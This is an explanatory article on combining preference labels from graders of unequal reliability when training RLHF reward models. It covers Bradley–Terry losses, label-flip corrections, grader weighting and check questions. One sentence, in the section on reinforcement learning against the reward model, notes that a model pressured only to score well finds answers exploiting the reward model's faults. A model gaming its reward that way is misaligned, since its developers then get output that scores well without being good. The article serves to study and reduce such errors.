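# Tiered labelling of preference data: combining graders of unequal reliability when training reward models

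## Preference labels, graders and reward models

Tiered labelling is a way of handling preference labels when the graders who produce them differ in accuracy and price. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a grader judged better. The grader can be a paid crowd worker, a specialist, an ordinary user or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare answers. Developers collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model they plan to release to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A tiered scheme sorts the labels into groups of similar reliability and treats each group differently in training, whereas the ordinary scheme treats a crowd worker's guess the same as a specialist's considered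 verdict.

### From two answers to a label

RLHF uses comparisons because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even if they couldn't write a good one themselves, and qualities such as tone have no single correct version that a model could copy. So the developer has a model produce two answers to the same prompt, shows both to a grader and records the choice. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

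Suppose a user asks what dose of a certain antibiotic an 82-year-old with failing kidneys should take. Answer A is long and neatly laid out, and gives the standard adult dose. Answer B is three sentences long and correctly gives a lower dose, because damaged kidneys clear this drug slowly. A crowd worker reads both for a minute and picks A, which looks more thorough. An AI judge returns a verdict within seconds. A pharmacist spends a quarter of an hour checking the patient's kidney function against the dosing table and picks B. The times and the crowd worker's mistake are illustrative, but the price gap between human and AI labels is real. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than one cent, so the most expensive human labels cost more than a thousand times as much as an AI label.

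The pharmacist isn't necessarily the best grader. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 27 hospital pharmacists and a range of language models the same closed-book test on prescription errors, including wrong doses. On the single-choice questions, the pharmacist groups averaged between 83% and 90%, while the best model scored 94%, and newer models are stronger than those tested. The test used textbook cases, and a pharmacist with reference works at hand might perform differently, so the result doesn't settle who would do better on the kidney question. It does show that a developer has to measure each grader's accuracy rather than infer it from a job title.

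### Fitting the reward model

The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from a 1952 statistics paper. It gives each item a positive strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Lambert derives the form that reward models use by writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(A). The probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores.

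P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

To build the reward model, a developer takes a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the observed labels are as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss:

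loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model already scores answer B one point above answer A. The loss is then 0.31 for the pharmacist's label, which names B, and 1.31 for the crowd worker's, which names A. How strongly each label changes the score gap in training depends on the slope of the loss, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the label. This is 0.27 for the pharmacist's label and 0.73 for the crowd worker's. So when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken label has a stronger effect than a correct one, and that effect grows with the model's confidence. The formula doesn't account for who gave the label, and tiering tries to put that information back.

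Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the other language model against it. That model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal as maximising the average of

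r(x, y) − τ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where y is the answer, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and τ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a model under pure pressure to score well will find answers that exploit its faults. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference labels directly. On either route, a mistake that recurs in the labels can become a habit of the finished model. If graders keep picking the longer answer about a dose, the model learns to write at length about doses.

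### Two senses of "coarse"

People often call cheap labels coarse, which can mean either that they are less accurate or that they make fewer distinctions. A label is inaccurate when, for example, the crowd worker picks A although B is better. A grader who may only answer "A" or "B" makes few distinctions, and cannot record whether B is slightly clearer or A is dangerous. A label can have one defect without the other. The pharmacist's one-word verdict is accurate but makes few distinctions, while a hurried crowd worker's rating on a fine scale may only be inaccurate.

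Many datasets record how strongly a grader preferred one answer to the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six levels, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. According to Lambert, most developers then discard these ratings and keep only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward-model loss subtracted a margin from the score difference, so that a strongly preferred answer had to outscore the other by more. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

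The grades may still be worth keeping for another purpose, because stronger preferences may be more accurate. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer much better, they picked it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%), not far above the 50% expected by chance. With so few repeats, part of that gap could be luck, but the direction is what one would expect.

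### Reliability, tiers and two kinds of error

Reliability is the probability that a grader's label matches the reference judgement, either overall or on a given kind of case. A crowd worker might be right 85% of the time about which answer is politer but 55% of the time about doses (illustrative figures), and averaging the two figures would misstate both. Statisticians usually model an unreliable grader either as someone who reports the opposite of the true preference at a fixed rate or as someone whose choices depend only loosely on the difference between the answers' scores. A tier is a group of labels that a developer treats alike in training because they come from graders or procedures of similar reliability.

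A gold label, which serves as the reference judgement, comes from the most trusted procedure available. A silver label comes from a cheaper procedure, usually an AI judge, that gold labels helped to produce or check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes building a human-verified gold set and relabelling it using other procedures. AI labels matched the gold labels more often when humans guided the process, and more often still when the procedure also retrieved samples suited to the case. This last version outperformed human annotation without AI help.

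Gold labels rank highest, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average. Some of that agreement was due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.61. If a developer had used any one of these physicians' verdicts as gold labels, a colleague would have disagreed with some of them.

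Graders make both random and systematic errors, and collecting more labels averages out only the random ones. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the answers, as when a grader gets tired or clicks the wrong button. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five graders the figure is 84%. Systematic errors follow a feature of the answers, such as length. If crowd workers all pick the worse answer because it looks thorough, adding more crowd workers won't correct the label, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

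Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but only slightly biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This seems a fair first guess about AI judges, but it probably understates the bias of humans, who also favour long, well-formatted and flattering answers. An inconsistent human grader's errors may not be random either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) expect disagreement to be mostly random where graders share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort them. These conditions plausibly hold when graders judge clear differences in quality, but often fail on questions of value. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent graders from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

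### Accuracy and consistency

A grader is consistent if they give the same label when asked again, and accurate if their label matches the reference. Consistency is much easier to measure, since it only requires repeating the question, and it is tempting to report it as accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a grader who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person will pass any retest while measuring something other than what the developer wanted.

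In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026), two evaluators without clinical training compared 120 pairs of AI answers to health questions. They agreed on 110 pairs, and each preferred the company's new system about two thirds of the time. This agreement is very high, but it doesn't show whether the preferred answers were medically better. The new system also wrote longer answers, and among the 22 pairs of roughly equal length, the two evaluators favoured it in 59% and 50% of cases. Twenty-two pairs are too few to show that length caused the preference, and longer answers may have covered more of each question, but the evaluators' agreement doesn't rule out an effect of length either.

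An AI judge may give the same verdict each time it sees two answers in the same order only because it favours one position, and then reverse that verdict when the answers are swapped. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested three small open-weight models as judges and found that swapping the answers reversed the verdict on between 24% and 45% of pairs.

### How often graders agree

Two graders normally agree less often than either is correct. If both are right 80% of the time and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A modest agreement rate can therefore come from fairly good graders, but it can also come from graders who share an error, since shared errors raise agreement.

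Published rates of disagreement between graders vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Much of the evidence comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with two tiers of graders. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has labels from two experts with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowd workers. Jha compared the two experts on each pair and counted a disagreement even when one chose a tie and the other chose a winner. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at all four graders and counted pairs on which any two favoured opposite answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *TaP* (2025) measured the share of 300 sampled pairs on which two graders gave the same label. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), two qualified reviewers rated how well AI answers flagged dosing concerns for patients such as the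 elderly or those with kidney disease.

| Graders | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same person, three days apart | same side on 68% of 75 pairs | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 |
| Two experts, MultiPref | same label on 50% of pairs | Jha, 2026 |
| Four graders, MultiPref | opposed preferences on 39% of pairs | *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 |
| Three to five graders, HelpSteer2 | opposed preferences on 24% of pairs | *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 |
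| Two human graders, general prompts | same label on nearly 80% of pairs | *TaP*, 2025 |
| Two AI judges, same prompts | same label on over 90% of pairs | *TaP*, 2025 |
| AI judges against two non-clinicians, health answers | same choice on 73% to 90% of pairs | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| Two qualified reviewers, dose adjustment | same rating on 77% of answers | *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare*, 2025 |

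It is reasonable to expect two people comparing ordinary chat answers to agree between 60% and 80% of the time. If a reported figure is well above that, it is worth checking how the researchers prepared the data. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they first kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. This filtering may well be sensible for training, but the resulting kappa does not measure how often graders agree.

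Tiers can also differ in ways that averaging more labels does not remove. Jha selected the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Some of this disagreement is coincidence, because each group had only two graders per pair, but a reward model trained on one group's labels will differ somewhat from a model trained on the other's.

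The developer of a tiered scheme therefore has to make four decisions. The first is whom to ask. The kidney question could go to the AI judge alone, or also to the pharmacist if that seems worth the extra ten dollars. The second is how far to trust each grader, preferably on this kind of question and not just on average. The third is whether to use each label at full weight, at reduced weight, after correction or not at all. The fourth is what to check the graders against. This choice constrains the others, because if the developer uses the pharmacist's labels as the gold standard and the pharmacist is wrong about this drug, every grader who gets the dose right will look unreliable.

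## How much each label should count when reliability is known

Even when a developer knows how often each grader is right, the weight a label should get depends on how the developer uses it. The formula for combining several votes into a verdict on one pair differs from the formula for training a reward model on labels spread over many pairs.

### Votes on a single pair

Take the kidney question again, and suppose that a specialist is right about such questions 90% of the time and each crowd worker 70% of the time (illustrative figures). Before anyone votes, answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one. A vote for B from a grader with reliability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if B is better as it is if A is better. By Bayes' rule, the specialist's vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9, and a crowd worker's vote multiplies them by 7/3. If the graders err independently,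 these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

The specialist's vote has a weight of 2.20 and a crowd worker's has 0.85. Two crowd workers who pick A have a combined weight of 1.69, so a specialist who picks B outvotes them. Three crowd workers have a combined weight of 2.54, which is enough to outvote the specialist. Both results are close, since B has a 62% chance of being better in the first case and A has a 59% chance in the second. A grader who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, because reversing that grader's vote makes it as useful as the vote of a grader who is right 70% of the time.

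With one specialist and two crowd workers, an unweighted majority is right 87% of the time, which is less often than the specialist alone. Adding a third crowd worker and using the proper weights raises accuracy only to 91%. The crowd votes are mostly useful for estimating confidence. If two crowd workers agree with the specialist, the specialist's label is 98% likely to be right, compared with 62% if both disagree. These figures assume that graders make independent errors. When graders share a mistake, as AI judges often do, the weighted sum counts it several times.

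### Two models of grader error

Most training sets have only one label for many of their pairs, so a vote among graders may not be possible. The reward model learns from patterns across pairs, and the developer needs a formula that connects the score gap Δ (A's score minus B's) to the labels a fallible grader will give. The grader's error rate is e = 1 − p.

The label-flip model assumes that the grader reports the true preference with probability p and its opposite otherwise:

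P(label names A) = (1 − e) σ(Δ) + e σ(−Δ) = e + (1 − 2e) σ(Δ)

The "true preference" is itself uncertain, because under the Bradley–Terry model a faithful grader would pick A only with probability σ(Δ). The resulting label may then also be flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bases its correction on this model, with the same flip rate e for every pair.

The scaled-sensitivity model instead multiplies the score gap by a number β that belongs to the grader:

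P(label names A) = σ(βΔ)

A grader with β = 0 picks at random, and a grader with a very large β always picks the higher-scoring answer. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as a common way to model differences in expertise, and point out that a single β may be too crude for a grader who is reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

The two models make nearly the same predictions for close calls but different predictions for obvious ones. When Δ is near zero, a flip rate of e has the same effect as a sensitivity of β = 1 − 2e, so a 70% grader in the flip model (e = 0.3) corresponds to β = 0.4. The table shows how often each kind of grader would pick the higher-scoring answer.

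| Score gap | Faithful grader | Label-flip, e = 0.3 | Scaled sensitivity, β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 70% | 92% |

In the flip model, a grader is as likely to misreport an obvious preference as a subtle one. This describes errors like wrong clicks and accidentally swapped answers. In the scaled-sensitivity model, a grader makes most mistakes when the answers are close in quality and almost none when one is far better. This describes an attentive grader who can't see fine differences. Real graders probably make both kinds of mistake. In the small retest described earlier, strong preferences changed less often than weak ones, as the scaled-sensitivity model would predict, but people still reversed some strong preferences.

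If sensitivity is the main problem, a grader's reliability depends on how far apart the answers' scores are. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out a grader's average accuracy when the scores of answers to a prompt are normally distributed. With β = 1, the grader is right on 67% of pairs when the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and on 78% when it is 2. A developer who measures reliability on pairs of very different answers will therefore overestimate it for pairs of similar ones.

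### What one label is worth in training

Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information, which is the amount it adds to the precision of an estimate. Four labels with information 0.04 each pin down a score gap as well as one label with 0.16. For the flip model, write P for σ(Δ) and Q for the probability e + (1 − 2e)P that the label names A. Q changes with Δ at the rate (1 − 2e)P(1 − P), and the variance of a yes-or-no label is Q(1 − Q). The information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

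information = (1 − 2e)² P²(1 − P)² / [Q(1 − Q)]

When a pair is exactly tied, P and Q are both one half and the formula reduces to (1 − 2e)²/4. This gives 0.16 for a label that is 90% accurate and 0.04 for one that is 70% accurate, so one 90% label should count as much as four 70% labels. The ratio is larger for pairs where the preference is clearer.

| True preference for A | Information, 90% label | Information, 70% label | 70% labels needed to match one 90% label |
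| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.0058 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 0.00065 | 0.000074 | 8.8 |

The ratio approaches 9.3 as the preference becomes certain. Graders should almost always give a clear-cut pair the same label, so a surprising label would be very informative if it weren't so likely to be a flip. The table also shows that any label on such a pair adds little information about the exact size of the gap.

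Chowdhury and colleagues show that learning from labels with flip rate e takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as learning from clean ones. This is about 1.6 times as many for the 90% grader and 6.3 times for the 70% grader, which gives the same fourfold ratio. The result comes from an upper bound on the error of a simplified language model, so it indicates how the number of labels needed grows with the flip rate but doesn't predict the number for a particular training run.

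Under scaled sensitivity, a label carries information β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)), so a less sensitive grader's label can carry more information than a more sensitive grader's when the gap Δ between the answers is large. On a tie, one label from a grader with β = 0.8 carries as much information as four from graders with β = 0.4. At a gap of three, it carries only 1.7 times as much as one of theirs, and at a gap of six, the less sensitive grader's label carries over twice as much as the more sensitive grader's. At large gaps, the more sensitive grader picks the same answer nearly every time, which establishes the order of the answers but reveals little about the distance between them.

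Therefore, no single number of crowd labels equals one specialist label, and the voting formula does not supply one. Its weights have a ratio of 2.6 to 1, but they describe votes already cast and do not account for how often crowd workers' votes cancel each other out. After accounting for this cancellation, the specialist's vote moves the log-odds toward the truth by 1.76 on average and a crowd worker's by 0.34, a ratio of about five.

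### Mixing tiers without a model of error

Pooling all the labels and training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats every label as faithful. Suppose 90% of people would prefer A to B. A grader who flips 30% of labels will name A with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, and a reward model trained on those labels will fit that probability instead of 0.90. This reduces the score gap between A and B from 2.20 to 0.66 (the match with the probability is a coincidence). A grader who flips only 10% of labels will name A with probability 0.82, which reduces the gap to 1.52.

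A grader's reliability limits the reward gap a model can learn from their labels. Even if everyone prefers A, a grader who is right 70% of the time will choose it only 70% of the time, so the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. For a grader who is right 90% of the time, the limit is 2.20. These limits are the same as the graders' voting weights.

When one tier labels everything, this kind of shrinkage does not change the order of the answers. Sun and colleagues stress that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly when the developer picks the highest-scoring one. But a smaller gap between scores weakens the incentive in reinforcement learning, which weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

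Shrinkage does more damage when different tiers label different kinds of pair. Suppose crowd workers label pairs that differ in clarity and specialists label pairs that differ in completeness. One answer deserves 2.20 points more than another for clarity and 1.50 less for completeness, so it should win by 0.70. Training on the pooled labels shrinks its clarity advantage to 0.66 but its completeness disadvantage only to 1.12. If the two add up, the better answer loses by 0.46, even though neither group of graders was biased against it.

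### Four remedies for a known error rate

The simplest remedy is to multiply each label's loss by a weight. Near a tie, the best weights are proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the grader's error rate, or 0.8 for the specialist and 0.4 for the crowd worker. A label's average pull toward the truth is its weight multiplied by the excess of right labels over wrong ones, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the specialist and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the crowd worker. Weights that differ by a factor of two therefore match the fourfold difference in information, and using the information ratio as the weight would count reliability too heavily.

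Weighting reduces noise where the tiers overlap, because the better labels then dominate, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage. If only crowd workers labelled a certain kind of pair, multiplying the loss on every such pair by 0.4 leaves the best-fitting preference at 0.66.

Label smoothing mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite. Write L(y) for the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded label and L(−y) for the loss on the reversed one:

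smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(y) + e L(−y)

Label smoothing stops the reward model from becoming very confident because of a single label, but when labels are flipped, it moves the reward model further from the true preference. Flips already make the labels understate the preference, and smoothing reduces it again by the same rule. If 30% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 0.90 appears as 0.66 in the labels, and with smoothing the reward model learns 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.56.

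The flip-corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in their method robust DPO, subtracts the reversed term:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(y) − e L(−y)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the true preference is y. The grader reports y with probability 1 − e and −y with probability e. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases gives L(y) a coefficient of [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e), which equals 1, and the coefficients of L(−y) cancel. On average, therefore, the developer minimises the loss that clean labels would have given, and the reward model learns 0.90.

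The correction increases variance. For the 70% grader (e = 0.3), the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75, so each label, right or wrong, counts for more than it would without correction. The standard deviation that flips add to the corrected loss on one pair is 1.15 times the score gap for this grader, compared with 0.38 times for the 90% grader. The correction can also cause problems for flexible models. Because L(−y) exceeds L(y) by exactly the score gap in favour of the recorded answer, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times that gap. A reward model that memorises a pair can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming bounded parameters, but in practice a developer would need early stopping or some other restraint.

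The remaining option is to put the error model in the likelihood and minimise

−log[(1 − e) σ(Δ) + e σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is now the gap in favour of the recorded answer. The reward model's prediction passes through the grader's error rate before the loss compares it with the label, so an underlying preference of 0.90 correctly predicts labels that favour A 66% of the time. This also changes which labels matter most. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derived the strength of each label's pull on the score gap. It is the ordinary pull, 1 − P, multiplied by

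(1 − 2e)P / [(1 − 2e)P + e]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The multiplier is small when the model confidently disagrees with the label. At e = 0.5 it is zero, and above that it is negative, so the label pushes the scores the other way.

The kidney question shows the difference. As before, the reward model already scores B, the correct answer, one point higher. The pharmacist counts as a 90% reliable grader.

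| Treatment | What the model learns from 70% labels when the true preference is 0.90 | Pull of the crowd worker's wrong label | Pull of the pharmacist's right label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Weights of 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Label smoothing | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Flip-corrected loss | 0.90 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Error model in the likelihood | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

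Only the likelihood both recovers the true preference and gives correct labels more influence than wrong ones. However, a reward model that is wrong early in training will discount the labels that could correct it. Starting from an ordinary fit reduces this risk. The likelihood also does not identify which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) proved that even someone who knew the true score gap was one point, and thought a flip as likely as not, would be wrong 27% of the time about whether a single label had flipped.

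For tiers with known error rates, the likelihood looks like the best default if label flips describe the errors fairly well. For graders who mainly struggle with close calls, the corresponding loss multiplies the score gap by the grader's β.

### Graded labels and ties

A label needn't be all or nothing. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, let the label Z take any value from 0 to 1 and train with

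loss = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

Liu and colleagues turn each grade into a number, Z. A clear preference for A is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. They assume only that Z equals the true preference probability on average. If 80% of people prefer A, graders with three options could satisfy this by choosing "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. The average is 0.8, as it would be with yes-or-no labels, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the reward model is trained toward the same target with less noise. To give the grades a numerical meaning, they suggest telling graders that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

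In a test of this, a large reward model generated labels at different levels of detail for two small models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs came from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

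Most of the gain came from adding a "same" option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point. The simulated labels were constructed to satisfy the averaging assumption, but human labels may not satisfy it. If "much better" from a hurried crowd worker corresponds to a preference of 0.75, recording it as 1 reintroduces the error that the method is meant to remove.

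In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of labels fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench varied by a point or two between 0% and 75% ties, without a clear trend, and collapsed at 100%, where the labels contain no information about which answer is better. Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the scores. The Gemma model's loss against the exact probabilities fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with a quarter of the labels tied. This suggests that discarding ties removes a useful check on overconfident scores.

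The graded loss also makes it easier to see what goes wrong with label smoothing. Smoothing a label of 1 from a grader who is right 70% of the time is the same as recording Z = 0.7. That value means that 70% of people prefer the answer, but here the 70% is the grader's accuracy. To keep the average of Z correct, Z must be replaced with (Z − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the grader's error rate. For this grader, a label of 1 becomes 1.75 and a label of 0 becomes −0.75, which reproduces the flip-corrected loss.

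The same distinction applies to ties. When a trusted grader marks two answers as "same", that is evidence that they deserve equal scores, and training should pull the scores together. A label from someone who guesses at random is not evidence, so it should not affect the scores. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a loss that pulls scores together for pairs that look tied. Luo and colleagues treat a tie as a label with a reliability of one half, which has no effect on training. This discards useful evidence if the grader compared the answers and found them equal.

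### Experiments with deliberate errors

The early experiments mostly showed that label noise worsens results and that the choice of loss function matters. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the preference labels. The average reward, on a scale up to 1, was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.88 with uncorrected DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the flip-corrected loss. Smoothing helped when they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, where the rewards were 0.78 uncorrected, 0.87 smoothed and 0.94 corrected. The conditions favoured correction because the flips were random, the rate was known, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

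Sun and colleagues instead used scaled sensitivity, with β set so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They trained reward models for six small language models on 40,000 simulated labels, comparing the Bradley–Terry model with ordinary classifiers that look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers declined less as errors increased. These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. Their 38% also isn't comparable with a 38% flip rate, because most of the mistakes fell on pairs where the two answers were close in quality.

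Luo and colleagues compared the remedies more directly in simulations in October 2026. They generated data from a known preference function, flipped labels at random and measured how far each method's estimate was from that function, as a fraction of the function's size. They chose each correction's assumed flip rate using clean validation data.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Flip-corrected loss | Error model in the likelihood |
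| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The results fit the algebra. Smoothing does worse than no correction at every flip rate, and the likelihood does slightly but consistently better than the flip-corrected loss. Almost all of the improvement is in the size of the estimated preferences. Random flips also made the direction of the estimates, which determines how answers rank, less accurate. The average angle from the truth was 0.38 radians, against 0.15 with correct labels. This error was random scatter rather than bias, and none of the corrections in the table reduced it by more than a few per cent.

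Results on a real language model are less encouraging for methods that use only a known error rate. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons with some labels flipped. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Flip-corrected loss | Luo and colleagues' method |
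| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Even with the exact flip rate, the flip-corrected loss recovered only about a third of the performance lost when 30% of labels were flipped. The researchers' own method, which estimates each label's reliability from how strongly the model's predictions contradict it, lost no performance, and the method of Cho and colleagues did about equally well. Both methods also beat DPO by three or four points when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage is unrelated to the flips. The original labels may have contained mistakes, or the methods may help training in some other way. The experiment didn't include the likelihood with a fixed error rate, so its advantage over the flip-corrected loss remains untested on this task.

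Corrections that use a single known error rate assume that errors don't depend on the answers' content. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by estimating a flip rate for each pair from features such as the answers' length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, which made shorter answers look better. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, which is designed to resist noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that followed an irrelevant feature. The flip-corrected loss still improved the size of the estimated preferences, but their direction was as wrong as with no correction.

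Getting the error rate wrong also distorts the reward model, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true preference for response A is 0.90. If a grader flips 30% of labels and the developer assumes 20%, the model learns a preference of 0.77, which is still closer than the 0.66 it would learn without any correction. If the grader flips 20% and the developer assumes 30%, the labels favour A 74% of the time, but under the assumed error rate even the strongest preference could produce no more than 70%. Training will then keep widening the score gap, because no gap is large enough to match the labels. A developer who is unsure of a grader's error rate should therefore lean toward the lower estimate.

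## Estimating reliability from check questions and repeated labels

All of these corrections need each grader's error rate, which a developer can measure in two ways without training a reward model. The developer can mix questions with known answers into a grader's work and count the mistakes, or have several graders label the same pairs and estimate from their agreement how often each is right.

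### Check questions

A check question is a pair of answers with a gold label that the grader doesn't see. If a grader gets 40 out of 50 right, the estimated reliability is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057. The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±11 points, so the grader's true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. That uncertainty matters because, near a tie, a label from a 91% grader carries more than four times as much information as one from a 69% grader.

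Detecting a difference in reliability between two graders takes more check questions, because both estimates are uncertain. The table gives the number each grader must answer for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Reliabilities to tell apart | Checks per grader |
| --- | --- |
| 70% and 90% | about 60 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
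| 80% and 85% | about 900 |

With 50 or 60 checks per grader, a developer can justify two tiers that are 20 points apart. Three tiers at 70%, 80% and 90% need about 300 checks per grader, and tiers five points apart are impractical for most projects. At $10 per gold label, 900 check questions cost $9,000. The developer pays that once, but every crowd worker who answers the questions at $1 a label adds another $900. Reliability on particular kinds of case is even harder to measure. If the 50 checks cover five subjects equally, each subject gets only ten, which gives an interval of about ±25 points.

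Sorting graders by noisy scores also creates tiers where none exist. Suppose 100 graders are all right 80% of the time and each answers 50 checks. By luck alone, the top ten will average about 90% and the bottom ten about 70%. A developer who treated these scores as true accuracy would give the top group's labels four times the influence of the bottom group's, even though the two groups are equally accurate. It is safer to define tiers by something the developer knew beforehand, such as whether the graders are crowd workers or pharmacists, and to pool the checks within each tier. Ten checks from each of 100 crowd workers are enough to estimate the group's average accuracy to within about three percentage points, although they reveal little about any one worker.

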